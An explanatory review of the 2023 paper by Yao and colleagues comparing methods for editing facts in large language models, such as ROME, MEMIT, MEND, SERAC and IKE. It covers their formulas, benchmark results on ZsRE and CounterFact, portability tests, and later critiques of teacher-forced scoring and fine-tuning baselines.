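# "Editing Large Language Models: Problems, Methods, and Opportunities" (Yao et al., 2023): the comparison, its tests and its findings

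## What model editing is and which methods the paper compared

Model editing changes the answer that a trained language model gives about a chosen fact, without retraining the model or changing its other behaviour. Models need such corrections because they pick up errors in training, and because their training text stops at some date, so a model can go on naming a head of government who has since left office. Retraining a large model to correct one answer costs too much. Fine-tuning, which continues the training on the single corrected example, costs little but tends to overfit, so the model may learn that one sentence but fail on a rephrasing of it and change its other answers. From 2020 onwards, researchers published a series of more targeted techniques.

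*Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) compared these techniques. Seven of its eight authors were at Zhejiang University and one was at the National University of Singapore. They posted the first version on 22 May 2023 and published a revision that December at EMNLP, a leading conference on natural language processing. They wrote that nobody had compared editing methods comprehensively under uniform experimental conditions, and earlier papers support this claim. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) measured side effects as a statistical distance between the model's outputs before and after an edit, while *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) counted correct answers to an unrelated question. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) had to leave a recent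 rival method, SERAC, out of its comparison because SERAC's code was not yet public.

The conference version covers nine published methods and a fine-tuning baseline. The May version had only eight. The ninth, IKE, edits through the prompt. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2023) posted it in *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* on the same day as the May version. Yao and colleagues used two existing datasets and built new tests of how far an edit carries over to related facts and what it damages.

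Yao and colleagues put their code in a public repository called EasyEdit, which they had already named in a footnote to the May version of their paper. According to the repository's page, *An Easy-to-use Knowledge Editing Framework for Large Language Models*, the group started the project in March 2023, released version 0.0.1 in July and posted a paper on the toolkit on 15 August. That paper, *EasyEdit* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), uses the comparison's method categories and its test of related facts, and six of the comparison's eight authors worked on both. As of June 2024, the toolkit did not support three of the nine methods compared (T-Patcher, KE and CaliNET), so it could not reproduce the whole comparison. Later researchers have relied on such shared code, and its bugs may have affected their work. *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing moral judgements, dropped one method,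 MEND, because of unexpected results that probably came from a bug in the library.

### The task and three ways to score it

Yao and colleagues illustrate the task with the question of who is the president of the US. The unedited model answers Donald Trump, and the desired answer is Joe Biden. The question $x_e$ and the new answer $y_e$ form the edit descriptor. The model is $f_\theta$ with its original weights $\theta$ and $f_{\theta_e}$ after the edit. An edit is needed only if $f_\theta(x_e) \neq y_e$, and it must at least make $f_{\theta_e}(x_e) = y_e$.

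The new answer should also appear when a user words the question differently, and nothing else should move. The inputs that an edit ought to affect make up its scope, $I(x_e, y_e)$. Unrelated inputs lie outside, in $O(x_e, y_e)$. The ideal edited model then behaves as follows:

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_{\theta_e}(x) &= y_e && \text{for every } x \text{ in } I(x_e, y_e), \\
f_{\theta_e}(x) &= f_\theta(x) && \text{for every } x \text{ in } O(x_e, y_e).
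\end{aligned}
$$

Taken literally, the upper line fits only rephrasings. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022), whose account of the task Yao and colleagues follow, counts every input whose true answer the edit changes as in scope. If an edit makes Boris Johnson the prime minister of the UK, the scope includes the question of where Johnson is prime minister, and the right answer is a country, not the name in the descriptor. Yao and colleagues write more cautiously that the scope "usually" covers $x_e$ and its equivalence neighbourhood $N(x_e, y_e)$, meaning related inputs such as rephrased questions. Their basic measures cover no other in-scope inputs.

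Reliability is the share of edited questions to which the model gives the new answer:

$$
\mathbb{E}_{x'_e,\, y'_e \sim \{(x_e, y_e)\}} \; \mathbb{1}\{\operatorname{argmax}_y f_{\theta_e}(y \mid x'_e) = y'_e\}
$$

Here argmax picks the model's most probable answer, $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average. The result for a single edit is either 0 or 1, so the percentages in the paper are averages over a test set.

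Generalization is the same share, measured on rephrasings of the edited questions. Only the pool of inputs changes:

$$
\mathbb{E}_{x'_e,\, y'_e \sim N(x_e, y_e)} \; \mathbb{1}\{\operatorname{argmax}_y f_{\theta_e}(y \mid x'_e) = y'_e\}
$$

Locality is the share of unrelated questions on which the model's output is the same as before the edit:

$$
\mathbb{E}_{x'_e,\, y'_e \sim O(x_e, y_e)} \; \mathbb{1}\{f_{\theta_e}(y \mid x'_e) = f_\theta(y \mid x'_e)\}
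$$

This last comparison does not use the correct answer. A model that answered an unrelated question wrongly before the edit, and gives the same wrong answer afterwards, gets full marks. In the May version, Yao and colleagues wrote that the edited model should "remain accurate" on unrelated inputs, although their formula already measured agreement with the old model. The wording of the conference version matches the formula.

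### Two families of methods

Yao and colleagues sort the methods by whether they change the model's original weights. Among those that don't, SERAC and IKE store the edits in a memory and consult it when a question arrives, while T-Patcher and CaliNET add new neurons to the network. Among those that do, KN, ROME and MEMIT find where the model seems to store a fact and rewrite it there, an approach the paper calls locate-then-edit. KE and MEND train a second network to predict the right weight changes, an approach called meta-learning.

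All of these except SERAC and IKE work on the feed-forward layers. A transformer, the usual architecture of a language model, is a stack of similar blocks, and the feed-forward layer is the part of each block that processes each token position separately (a token is a word or a piece of one). Earlier work had suggested that feed-forward layers act as key-value memories, in which a pattern in the input is the key and the layer returns a stored value.

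The groups are less distinct than they look in the diagram. In May, Yao and colleagues still classified T-Patcher and CaliNET as memory-based methods, along with SERAC. They describe GRACE, which keeps a codebook of replacement values inside the model, but did not run it. GRACE is listed under "additional parameters" in the conference version and as memory-based in the EasyEdit paper.

### Editing with a memory or with added neurons

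SERAC wraps the base model and never touches its weights. It has a list of stored edits, a scope classifier, and a counterfactual model, which is a second and much smaller language model that answers as if the edit were true. When a question $x'$ arrives, the classifier estimates for every stored edit the probability that $x'$ falls within its scope. SERAC picks the edit $z_e^{i^*}$ with the highest probability, $\beta$, and applies one rule:

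$$
\tilde f(x') =
\begin{cases}
f_{\text{base}}(x') & \beta < 0.5 \\
h_\psi(z_e^{i^*}, x') & \beta \geq 0.5
\end{cases}
$$

If the score is below one half, the base model answers the question as it would have without any edits. Otherwise the counterfactual model $h_\psi$ answers it using the stored edit, without involving the base model. When Yao and colleagues ran the method on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, the counterfactual model had 162 million.

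Both added parts need training before the first edit, and Mitchell and colleagues train them separately. The classifier learns from pairs of an edit and an input, labelled 1 if the input is in scope and 0 if not. In the variant that needs less compute, it turns the edit and the input into vectors and judges relevance by the distance between them. The counterfactual model learns to produce the right in-scope answer when given the edit. Mitchell and colleagues gave up on changing weights because they suspected that a gradient, the direction in which training would nudge the weights, carries too little information about how far an edit should reach. Their approach also allows any piece of text to serve as an edit. After they stored "Topic: bananas Sentiment: negative", a small chat model's replies about bananas turned from fond to dismissive.

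IKE does without a second language model. It relies on in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Zheng and colleagues build the prompt for an edit from 32 such examples. A sentence encoder turns the new fact, with its old and new answers, into a vector, does the same for the facts in a training corpus, and returns the 32 nearest neighbours. Each becomes a short demonstration that states a new fact and then poses a question with its answer, in one of three patterns:

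- A copy demonstration repeats the new fact word for word as the question.
- An update demonstration rephrases it. The new fact is that Einstein specialised in math, so the answer to which subject Einstein studied is math.
- A retain demonstration asks about something else. Messi now plays tennis, and the answer to who produced Google is still Larry Page.

The demonstrations are ordered from least to most similar, followed by the fact to be edited and the user's question. IKE has no gate like SERAC's classifier, so the new fact precedes every question, related or not, and the model has to infer from the examples whether it applies. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-J only the new fact, the model still preferred the old answer on 37.9% of neighbouring facts that the edit should not have changed. With the 32 demonstrations, the figure was 77.0%. The gain on rephrasings was much smaller, from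 91.0% to 95.2%. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the fixed order of the three patterns as a weakness, and its retriever mixes them afresh for each edit.

T-Patcher freezes the model and adds one neuron to the last feed-forward layer for each mistake. It trains that neuron to take effect only when the mistake comes up. Because GPT-J can get several tokens of one answer wrong, Yao and colleagues allowed up to five new neurons per edit. CaliNET also adds neurons, but it uses a group of them to handle several edits together. In GPT-J, these neurons were in the last two layers.

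### Changing the weights with a trained editor

MEND corrects the ordinary fine-tuning gradient before applying it. This is difficult because the gradient is so large. A weight matrix in a large model may have $d \approx 10{,}000$ rows and columns. Mitchell and colleagues calculated that even a linear network mapping the gradient of one such matrix to the simplest kind of change to it would need $2d^3$ parameters, or about two trillion.

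They avoid this with a fact of linear algebra. For a single token, the gradient of a layer's weight matrix is always the product of two vectors, $\delta u^\top$, where $u$ is the input to the layer and $\delta$ is the error signal at its output. A matrix of this form has rank one, and the two vectors, $2d$ numbers in all, contain everything in it. An edit then takes these steps:

1. Run the model on the question and the new answer, and record $u$ and $\delta$ at every layer open to editing.
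2. Pass both vectors through a small editor network, which returns altered versions $\tilde u$ and $\tilde\delta$.
3. Update the weights to $\tilde W = W - \alpha\, \tilde\delta\, \tilde u^\top$, where $\alpha$ is a learned step size. Where there are several tokens or several edits, add up their contributions.

Before training, MEND's editor network returns its input unchanged, so the method amounts to plain fine-tuning. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses. One is high when the edited model assigns a low probability to the new answer on a rephrased question. The other grows with the difference between the model's outputs before and after the edit on an unrelated input. These losses closely resemble the generalization and locality scores that Yao and colleagues later used to judge MEND, which gives it a legitimate advantage.

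KE, its forerunner, predicts the weight change for each fact using a bidirectional LSTM, an older type of network for sequences. Mitchell and colleagues had already found that KE failed on very large models.

### Locating a fact and rewriting it

KN uses gradients to find the "knowledge neurons" that contribute most to a given answer, then changes only the weights attached to them. ROME changes a whole matrix, which Meng and colleagues chose through an experiment on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They ran the model on a thousand factual statements such as "The Space Needle is in downtown Seattle", first normally, then with random noise on the subject's name, and then with the same noise but one internal state reset to its value from the normal run. If resetting a state brings the right answer back, that state must carry the fact. The noise lowered the probability of the right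 answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Resetting one state at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, restored 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward layers had an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions.

They concluded from this that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject while the model processes the subject's last token. ROME treats the second weight matrix $W$ of one such layer as a look-up table in which $Wk \approx v$, where the key $k$ represents a subject and the value $v$ represents what the model associates with it.

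To edit a fact, ROME needs a key $k_*$ for the subject. It puts short random texts in front of the subject's name, records the layer's internal activations at the name's last token, and averages them. Next it needs a value $v_*$. With all weights frozen, it searches by gradient descent for the layer output that makes the model produce the new answer, and it penalises outputs that alter how the model completes "[subject] is a". What remains is to write the pair into $W$ while disturbing the existing pairs, $K$ and $V$, as little as possible. This is a least-squares problem with one constraint:

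$$
\text{minimise } \|\hat W K - V\| \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*
$$

It has an exact solution, so this step needs no further training:

$$
\hat W = W + \Lambda (C^{-1} k_*)^\top, \qquad
\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1} k_*)^\top k_*}, \qquad
C = K K^\top
$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, as the constraint requires. For any other key $k$, the value shifts by $\Lambda$ times the scalar $k_*^\top C^{-1} k$. The matrix $C$ is an uncentred covariance of the existing keys, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text. Its inverse reduces the change along directions that many of those keys share. The formula requires $C$ to be invertible, which Yao and colleagues call a strong assumption.

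ROME's constraint admits one new fact at a time. In MEMIT, Meng and colleagues replace it with a compromise that minimises the squared error over old and new associations together, so that one formula stores a whole batch:

$$
\Delta = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1 K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad R = M_1 - W_0 K_1
$$

The columns of $K_1$ are the keys of the new facts, the columns of $M_1$ are the values those keys should return, and $R$ is the error that the old weights $W_0$ make on the new facts. $C_0$ has the same role as ROME's $C$, but is multiplied by a factor (typically 15,000) that sets how much weight the old memories get relative to the new ones.

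MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, because smaller changes to each layer leave the model more robust. On GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8. For each fact, it first finds the internal state at layer 8 that would produce the new answer. It then works upwards from layer 3, and at each layer $l$ it closes a fraction $1/(8 - l + 1)$ of the remaining gap between the current and target states at layer 8. Layer 3 therefore closes a sixth of the gap, layer 4 closes a fifth of the remainder, and layer 8 closes whatever is left. MEMIT runs the model again after editing each layer, since each edit changes the input to the layers above.

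It is unclear how much locating the facts contributes to these methods. In the May version, Yao and colleagues warned that the methods rely on a hypothesis about where facts are stored, which had not been widely validated, and that changing those weights could affect unrelated knowledge. The corresponding paragraph of the conference version omits this warning. Users often skip the locating experiment. *CounterMoral*, for example, ran ROME at EasyEdit's default layer without doing its own tracing.

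### What each method needs

Yao and colleagues list the requirements of the nine methods in a table, from which the following columns come.

| Method | Group | Training before the first edit | Several edits at once | Part it touches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | Memory | Yes | Yes | External models |
| IKE | Memory | No | No | The prompt |
| CaliNET | Added neurons | No | Yes | Feed-forward layers |
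| T-Patcher | Added neurons | No | No | Feed-forward layer |
| KE | Meta-learning | Yes | Yes | Feed-forward layers |
| MEND | Meta-learning | Yes | Yes | Feed-forward layers |
| KN | Locate-then-edit | No | No | Single neurons in feed-forward layers |
| ROME | Locate-then-edit | No | No | Second matrix of one feed-forward layer |
| MEMIT | Locate-then-edit | No | Yes | Second matrix of several feed-forward layers |

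ROME and MEMIT are marked "no" under training, but both need a covariance matrix before they can edit a model. For MEMIT on GPT-J, Yao and colleagues computed it from 100,000 samples of text. They also found that both methods suited only decoder-only models such as GPT-J, so they report no results for either method on T5-XL, their other main model.

Two papers from the same group disagree on the entry for IKE. Wang and colleagues put "yes" where Yao and colleagues put "no". The original description of IKE supports the "no". The method needs a stock of example facts and a sentence encoder, but the encoder is pretrained and the edit involves no training.

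In the fine-tuning baseline, FT-L, Yao and colleagues update one feed-forward matrix, at layer 21, and set no limit on how far its weights may move. Wang and colleagues use the same label for a version that caps the change to each weight, so the FT-L scores in the two papers come from different procedures.

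## Single edits on ZsRE and CounterFact, and how success was scored

Yao and colleagues first tested edits one at a time. They changed a fact, questioned the edited model and undid the change before making the next, so no edit could interfere with another. Earlier studies had mostly used models with fewer than a billion parameters, but this one used T5-XL, with three billion, and GPT-J, with six billion. T5-XL has an encoder that reads the question and a decoder that writes the answer, while GPT-J has only a decoder. The researchers mostly kept each method's default settings, but changed the optimiser for MEND in some GPT-J runs.

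The two datasets differ in how closely their "unrelated" questions resemble the edit. ZsRE consists of questions with short answers. Its rephrasings come from back-translation, in which software translates a question into another language and back, so the wording usually changes only a little. Its unrelated questions come from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries on any topic. CounterFact consists of statements to complete, and its new answers are false and initially improbable to the model. Its unrelated items keep the relation but swap the subject for a similar one. For example, after an edit that makes Windows 98 a product of IBM, the model must say who developed Windows Media Center. An imprecise edit is much more likely to change the answer to a question like that than to a random query.

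These are the GPT-J results of the conference version, in percent:

| Method | ZsRE reliability | ZsRE generalization | ZsRE locality | CounterFact reliability | CounterFact generalization | CounterFact locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 54.70 | 49.20 | 37.24 | 99.90 | 97.53 | 1.02 |
| SERAC | 90.16 | 89.96 | 99.90 | 99.78 | 99.41 | 98.89 |
| IKE | 99.96 | 99.87 | 59.21 | 99.61 | 72.67 | 35.57 |
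| CaliNET | 22.72 | 0.12 | 12.03 | 43.58 | 0.66 | 2.69 |
| T-Patcher | 97.12 | 94.95 | 96.24 | 100.00 | 83.98 | 8.37 |
| KE | 6.60 | 7.80 | 94.18 | 13.40 | 11.00 | 94.38 |
| MEND | 98.15 | 97.66 | 97.39 | 73.80 | 74.20 | 93.75 |
| KN | 11.34 | 9.40 | 90.03 | 1.66 | 1.38 | 58.28 |
| ROME | 99.18 | 94.90 | 99.19 | 99.80 | 86.63 | 93.61 |
| MEMIT | 99.23 | 87.16 | 99.62 | 99.90 | 73.13 | 97.17 |

Only SERAC and ROME do well in all six columns, scoring at least 89.96 and 86.63 respectively. MEMIT matches ROME on the edited question but generalizes less well to rephrasings. IKE loses locality on both datasets because every prompt includes the new fact.

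FT-L's CounterFact scores show why high reliability means little on its own. The edited model gives the new answer for 99.9% of the edited statements, but it also changes its output on 99% of the neighbouring ones. It has probably learned to complete any statement of that form with the new answer. High locality also means little on its own, because a method that does nothing would score 100. KE scores above 94 for locality on both datasets, although hardly any of its edits succeed.

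On GPT-J, T-Patcher's locality is 96.24 on ZsRE and 8.37 on CounterFact. Its added neurons evidently stay inactive on random queries but activate on statements that resemble the edited one. Yao and colleagues attribute the method's uneven results to model architecture, because in T5 the new neuron sits in the decoder and the encoder may keep the old fact. Architecture can't be the whole reason, since both of these scores come from the same model.

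On T5-XL, where ROME and MEMIT do not work, SERAC again does best, with no score below 98. IKE's ZsRE reliability falls to 67.00 and T-Patcher's to 30.52. Oddly, MEND answers rephrasings correctly more often than the edited questions themselves, by 89.80 to 78.80 on ZsRE and 93.40 to 81.40 on CounterFact. This may be because its training loss rewards the right answer to a rephrased question.

In their commentary, Yao and colleagues rank MEND behind ROME and SERAC. Their GPT-J results on ZsRE don't fully support this ranking, because MEND beats SERAC on reliability and both methods on generalization. On CounterFact, MEND trails both, with a reliability of 73.80.

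### Larger models

Yao et al. lacked the computing power to run every method on larger models, so they tested three on OPT-13B and GPT-NeoX-20B, both open decoder-only models. The cells below give reliability, generalization and locality, in that order.

| Method | Dataset | OPT-13B | GPT-NeoX-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | ZsRE | 22.23 / 6.08 / 99.74 | 99.34 / 95.49 / 99.79 |
| ROME | CounterFact | 36.85 / 2.86 / 95.46 | 99.80 / 85.45 / 94.54 |
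| MEMIT | ZsRE | 7.95 / 2.87 / 92.61 | 77.30 / 71.44 / 99.67 |
| MEMIT | CounterFact | 4.95 / 0.36 / 93.28 | 87.22 / 70.26 / 96.48 |
| IKE | ZsRE | 69.97 / 69.93 / 64.83 | 100.00 / 99.95 / 59.69 |
| IKE | CounterFact | 49.71 / 34.98 / 53.08 | 98.64 / 67.67 / 43.03 |

ROME does as well on the 20-billion-parameter model as on GPT-J but fails on the smaller OPT-13B, so size alone doesn't explain the failure. Yao and colleagues attribute it to the matrix inversion that both ROME and MEMIT require, because the matrix of existing keys in OPT-13B has no inverse. They also tried a least-squares approximation, but the results were poor.

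They did not trace why the matrix is singular. One plausible cause is OPT's activation function, ReLU, which turns every negative value into exactly zero. A neuron that stays at zero throughout the sample text adds a row and column of zeros to the matrix, which then has no inverse. They tested no other OPT model, so it is unclear whether the whole family has the problem.

MEMIT loses about 22 points of ZsRE reliability between GPT-J and GPT-NeoX-20B. Yao et al. attribute this to MEMIT's reliance on matrix computations in several layers. They also write that IKE's generalization and locality decline as models grow, but their CounterFact results support this only for generalization, which falls from 72.67 on GPT-J to 67.67 on GPT-NeoX-20B, while locality rises from 35.57 to 43.03.

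### Scoring the answers

Scores close to 100 suggest that a user who asks an edited model about the new fact will nearly always get the right answer. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested this and found that it was often false. They describe a common way of scoring edits, for which they cite Yao and colleagues among others, and break it down into four parts:

- The tester asks the bare question, worded exactly as in the edit.
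- While the model answers, the tester feeds it the correct earlier words of the answer, a practice called teacher forcing.
- The answer ends when it is as long as the correct one.
- The score is the share of tokens that match.

Their main example is the question of who wrote the song "If I Were a Boy". The correct answer is "BC Jean and Toby Gad". Treating each word as one token, the scoring goes like this:

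| Words of the answer already supplied | Model's next word | Correct word | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Beyoncé | BC | no |
| BC | Jean | Jean | yes |
| BC Jean | is | and | no |
| BC Jean and | Toby | Toby | yes |
| BC Jean and Toby | Gad | Gad | yes |

The model scores three out of five. Without teacher forcing, it answers "Beyoncé is the writer", which is wrong. Teacher forcing causes most of the inflation here, since a model that has just read "BC Jean and Toby" needs little knowledge to continue with "Gad". Partial credit then gives a score of 0.6 to an answer that has the wrong songwriter in first place.

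In another example, the question was when April Fools' Day ends at noon, and the target answer was "April 1st". One edited model produced "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Cutting this to the target's length gives it a perfect score and hides the contradiction that follows. Other models produced the right name and then repeated it over and over.

Yang and colleagues found that the published scoring code of ROME, IKE and EasyEdit uses teacher forcing, which means that the model receives the target answer as part of its input. EasyEdit's maintainers also describe their original evaluation method as token-level teacher forcing, in a project page entry dated 4 March 2025 that announces the newer method as an addition to it. The teacher-forcing code also differs from the reliability formula that Yao and colleagues published in 2023, which would give the song example a score of 0.

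The alternative, which Yang and colleagues call WILD, follows ordinary practice in question answering. The model receives a short instruction followed by the question, then writes its answer word by word from its own earlier output until it produces a stop signal such as a full stop or a line break. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then judges the whole answer right or wrong.

They scored six methods both ways on Llama-2, Mistral and Llama-3 models with seven or eight billion parameters. Besides ZsRE and CounterFact, they used a new dataset, QAEdit, with 19,249 items from three established question-answering collections. On QAEdit, they edited each model only on questions it had got wrong. The average reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell on all three datasets.

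| Dataset | Earlier scoring | Ordinary question answering |
|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 0.956 | 0.438 |
| CounterFact | 0.965 | 0.557 |
| QAEdit | 0.956 | 0.389 |

Under the earlier scoring, the methods do the same on QAEdit's questions as on ZsRE, so the questions are not the main reason for the gap.

However, the averages make the older methods look worse than they are, because they include GRACE and WISE, two of the six methods, which almost collapse under the new scoring and which Yao and colleagues did not test. On ZsRE with Llama-2, GRACE falls from 0.986 to 0.033, while ROME falls only from 0.964 to 0.741. For MEND, ROME and MEMIT, the three methods that both papers tested, the ZsRE average across models still drops sharply, from 0.93 to 0.67. The new scoring also shows differences that the earlier scoring hid. On Llama-2, the three methods were within two points of one another under the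 earlier scoring, but under ordinary question answering MEND scores 0.288 and ROME 0.741. On Mistral the order reverses, with MEND at 0.719 and ROME at 0.608.

Locality held up much better. Under the new scoring, ROME's locality was at least 0.839 in every combination of model and dataset, so the criticism mainly concerns whether the edited model produces the new fact, and much less whether a single edit damages other answers.

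### Which part of the scoring mattered most

Yang and colleagues varied each of the four parts one at a time, using Llama-3 and 3,000 QAEdit questions. Their results, arranged in sequence, show reliability falling as each realistic element replaces an artificial one. FT-M is their fine-tuning baseline.

| Scoring | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier scoring | 0.985 | 0.965 | 1.000 |
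| Instruction added before the question | 0.930 | 0.907 | 0.937 |
| Model also writes without help | 0.851 | 0.786 | 0.800 |
| Judge also replaces partial credit | 0.789 | 0.707 | 0.751 |
| Model also decides when to stop | 0.556 | 0.529 | 0.528 |

The last step lowers scores the most for all three methods. In their abstract, the researchers call teacher forcing the most severe problem, but they count the leaked length of the answer as part of it. When the two are separated, giving the model the correct words matters less than cutting off its output at the answer's length. With the bare question, removing those words lowers ROME's score by less than 0.02, whereas letting the model keep generating past the answer's length lowers it from 0.954 to 0.478.

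Whether running on is a failure of editing is debatable. The judge's instructions count a correct answer as wrong if the model repeats it, so some of the points were lost by models that learned the new fact but failed to stop. A user would still see a garbled reply. The row before is a better measure of whether the edit stored the fact, and ROME still scores 0.789 there.

The absolute scores also call for some caution. In the main experiment, which used 10,467 questions, ROME scored 0.691 with the same model and dataset as in the last row and what should be the same scoring. A random sample of 3,000 questions would not normally differ by 13 points, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

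Yang and colleagues describe their work as proof that the problem exists. They do not claim to have assessed all methods and models, and they offer no remedy. They tested only methods that work through a model's parameters and left out in-context methods, which they concede may do better at question answering. IKE has therefore not been tested this way, and neither has SERAC, the most consistent method in the 2023 table. They did not test GPT-J either, so nobody can correct the figures of Yao and colleagues by simple subtraction.

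### Fine-tuning as a baseline

Fine-tuning looks like a poor choice in the 2023 table, but later work suggests that this is partly because of the version tested, FT-L. FT-L uses a single prediction, at the last token, to raise the probability of all the words in the answer at once. EasyEdit's maintainers offer FT-M as an improvement. It trains the model to predict each word of the answer in turn and leaves the question out of the loss.

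For a one-token answer, the two are equivalent. This fits the 2023 results for FT-L, which were near perfect on CounterFact, where many answers are single words such as "Tamil", but only 54.70 on ZsRE. Yao and colleagues took their implementation from Meng and colleagues, whose code has this flaw according to *The Mirage of Model Editing*. They also wrote that FT-L did worse than ROME despite changing the same position in the network. It is doubtful that the position is the same for GPT-J, where FT-L changes a layer far above those edited by MEMIT, ROME's successor.

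On single edits, FT-M scored 1.000 for reliability on every model and dataset under the earlier scoring. Under ordinary question answering, it beat ROME in four of the nine combinations of model and dataset, for example by 0.611 to 0.585 on QAEdit with Llama-2, but lost to ROME on ZsRE with all three models. Like FT-L, it was weak on locality. On CounterFact, its locality under the new scoring was 0.592 with Llama-2 and 0.138 with Llama-3, while ROME scored 0.939 and 0.845. Better training therefore fixed fine-tuning's reliability, but its edits still spread to similar subjects far more than ROME's.

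Xiong, Tan and Chen (2025), in *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, found much the same with longer texts, where each edit teaches a passage instead of a single answer. They compared fine-tuning choices such as which tokens count in the loss and which layers to train. With one edit at a time, their best configuration beat the specialised editors on nearly every overall score. On Llama-3, its answers to the edited questions scored 99.95 out of 100 for similarity to the target text, compared with 40.31 for FT-L in earlier work. It changed unrelated answers somewhat more than the best specialised method did, with a locality of 81.11 against 86.24.

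The order of training can matter as well as the loss. In a test of 1,000 edits to one model, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, found that the order made a large difference to FT-M but almost none to FT-L, which stayed below 1% reliability either way. They too blame FT-L's loss. They then trained different parts of three models, one part at a time, and almost any part of any layer gave near-perfect reliability. A high reliability score is therefore poor evidence that an editing method has found where the model stores a fact.

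## Whether an edit reaches related facts and spares unrelated ones

A rephrased question is an easy test of an edit. ZsRE's rephrasings usually keep the subject's name, so a model can pass by recognising a familiar string. Yao and colleagues therefore added a pool of questions, $P(x_e, y_e)$, whose answers follow from the new fact. They named the share of correct answers to these questions portability. Its formula is the one for reliability, with this pool in place of the edited questions. The correct answer is now often different from the answer in the edit. The pool has three parts:

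- **Renamed subject.** The edit concerns the living being in which PRDM16, a gene, occurs. The follow-up question uses the gene's long name, "PR domain containing 16".
- **Reversed relation.** The edit changes Nebaioth's father from Ishmael to Babur. The model should then name Nebaioth as Babur's son.
- **One further step**, which the paper calls "one-hop". The edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan. The city Humphrey lived in as a student should then be Ann Arbor, not Dublin.

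### How the questions were made

For the further-step questions, Yao and colleagues began with the new answer, such as the University of Michigan, and generated a second fact about it, such as its location. They then used GPT-4 to write a question that leads from the original subject to that second fact. A model that cannot give the university's location would fail such a question even after a perfect edit, so the researchers gave T5-XL and GPT-J the university and the relation, and kept an item only if each model ranked the correct city among its ten most probable answers. People then checked that the facts were true and the questions fluent.

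This filter is fairly loose. A model passes even if it ranks the right city tenth, but it gets the follow-up question right only if it ranks the city first. Some later failures may therefore come from weak knowledge of the second fact rather than a failed edit.

For renamed subjects, the researchers took aliases from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and asked GPT-4 for synonyms where Wikidata had no entry. For reversed relations, they picked suitable relations by hand, searched for words such as "spouse", "father" and "sister", and had GPT-4 write the reversed questions. They wanted relations that pair one subject with one object, but a father can have several children. The Mughal emperor Babur had several sons, so a model that answers "Humayun" after the edit would still be right but would get no credit.

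The ZsRE version has 293 questions with renamed subjects, 385 with reversed relations and 1,037 with one further step.

### Results on related questions

These are the GPT-J scores in the conference version, in percent:

| Method | Renamed subject | Reversed relation | One further step |
|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 88.77 | 92.96 | 55.38 |
| MEMIT | 27.73 | 47.67 | 52.74 |
| ROME | 37.42 | 46.42 | 50.91 |
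| MEND | 42.45 | 0.00 | 11.34 |
| T-Patcher | 96.65 | 33.62 | 3.10 |
| SERAC | 17.79 | 1.30 | 5.53 |
| FT-L | 72.96 | 8.05 | 1.34 |

How well edits generalize depends on the method. Models edited with ROME or MEMIT answer about half of the reversed and further-step questions correctly, while SERAC, the most consistent method on the ordinary measures, fails almost completely. Yao and colleagues attribute SERAC's failure to its classifier and its small second model. The classifier has to link a question about Humphrey's city to an edit about a university. The small model then has to supply the location of the University of Michigan, a fact the researchers had tested only in GPT-J and T5-XL.

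ROME and MEMIT do worst when the same question uses a different name for the subject, which might seem the easiest test. Both methods look up a fact by a key computed from the subject's last token, and a new name produces a different key. T-Patcher and FT-L do much better on this test, but probably because their edits depend little on the subject's name. On CounterFact, edits with both methods changed the answers to more than nine in ten questions about similar subjects.

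Scores near 50 are hard to interpret without knowing how often the unedited model would have given the same answers. In the May version, Yao and colleagues reported that CaliNET on GPT-J got 29.77% of the further-step questions right, but most of its edits had failed, and failed edits can hardly explain the correct answers. Some questions may have the same answer before and after the edit, for example if both universities are in the same country. Partial credit under teacher forcing may also have raised some methods' scores, though MEND's 0.00 on reversed relations suggests that it did not raise all of them.

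Two of the further-step scores for GPT-J differ between versions of the paper. The conference version lists 1.34 for FT-L and 11.34 for MEND, while the May version lists 1.94 and 0.08. The May version does contain the ZsRE figures 1.34 and 11.34, but under T5-XL. The other four methods that appear in both tables have the same GPT-J scores in both. MEND's true score on GPT-J could therefore be 11.34 or close to zero, and Yao and colleagues do not comment on the change.

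A larger model made little difference. On GPT-NeoX-20B, the further-step scores were 51.03 for ROME, 49.58 for MEMIT and 58.97 for IKE.

### Why IKE is a different case

IKE has by far the best overall results, but it supplies the new fact in the prompt. If the prompt states that Nebaioth's father is Babur, the model can read the name of Babur's son there. With ROME, the model has to produce the same information from its altered weights. A later survey by the same group, *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024), classes IKE's approach as "resorting to external knowledge" and ROME's as "editing intrinsic knowledge".

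The difference also affects how to interpret IKE's weak locality. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026), which compares weight changes with a similar prompt-based method, treats such losses as interference that ends when the prompt is removed, not as lasting damage to the model. In practice, however, it is often unclear in advance which questions need the new fact and which should be asked without the prompt.

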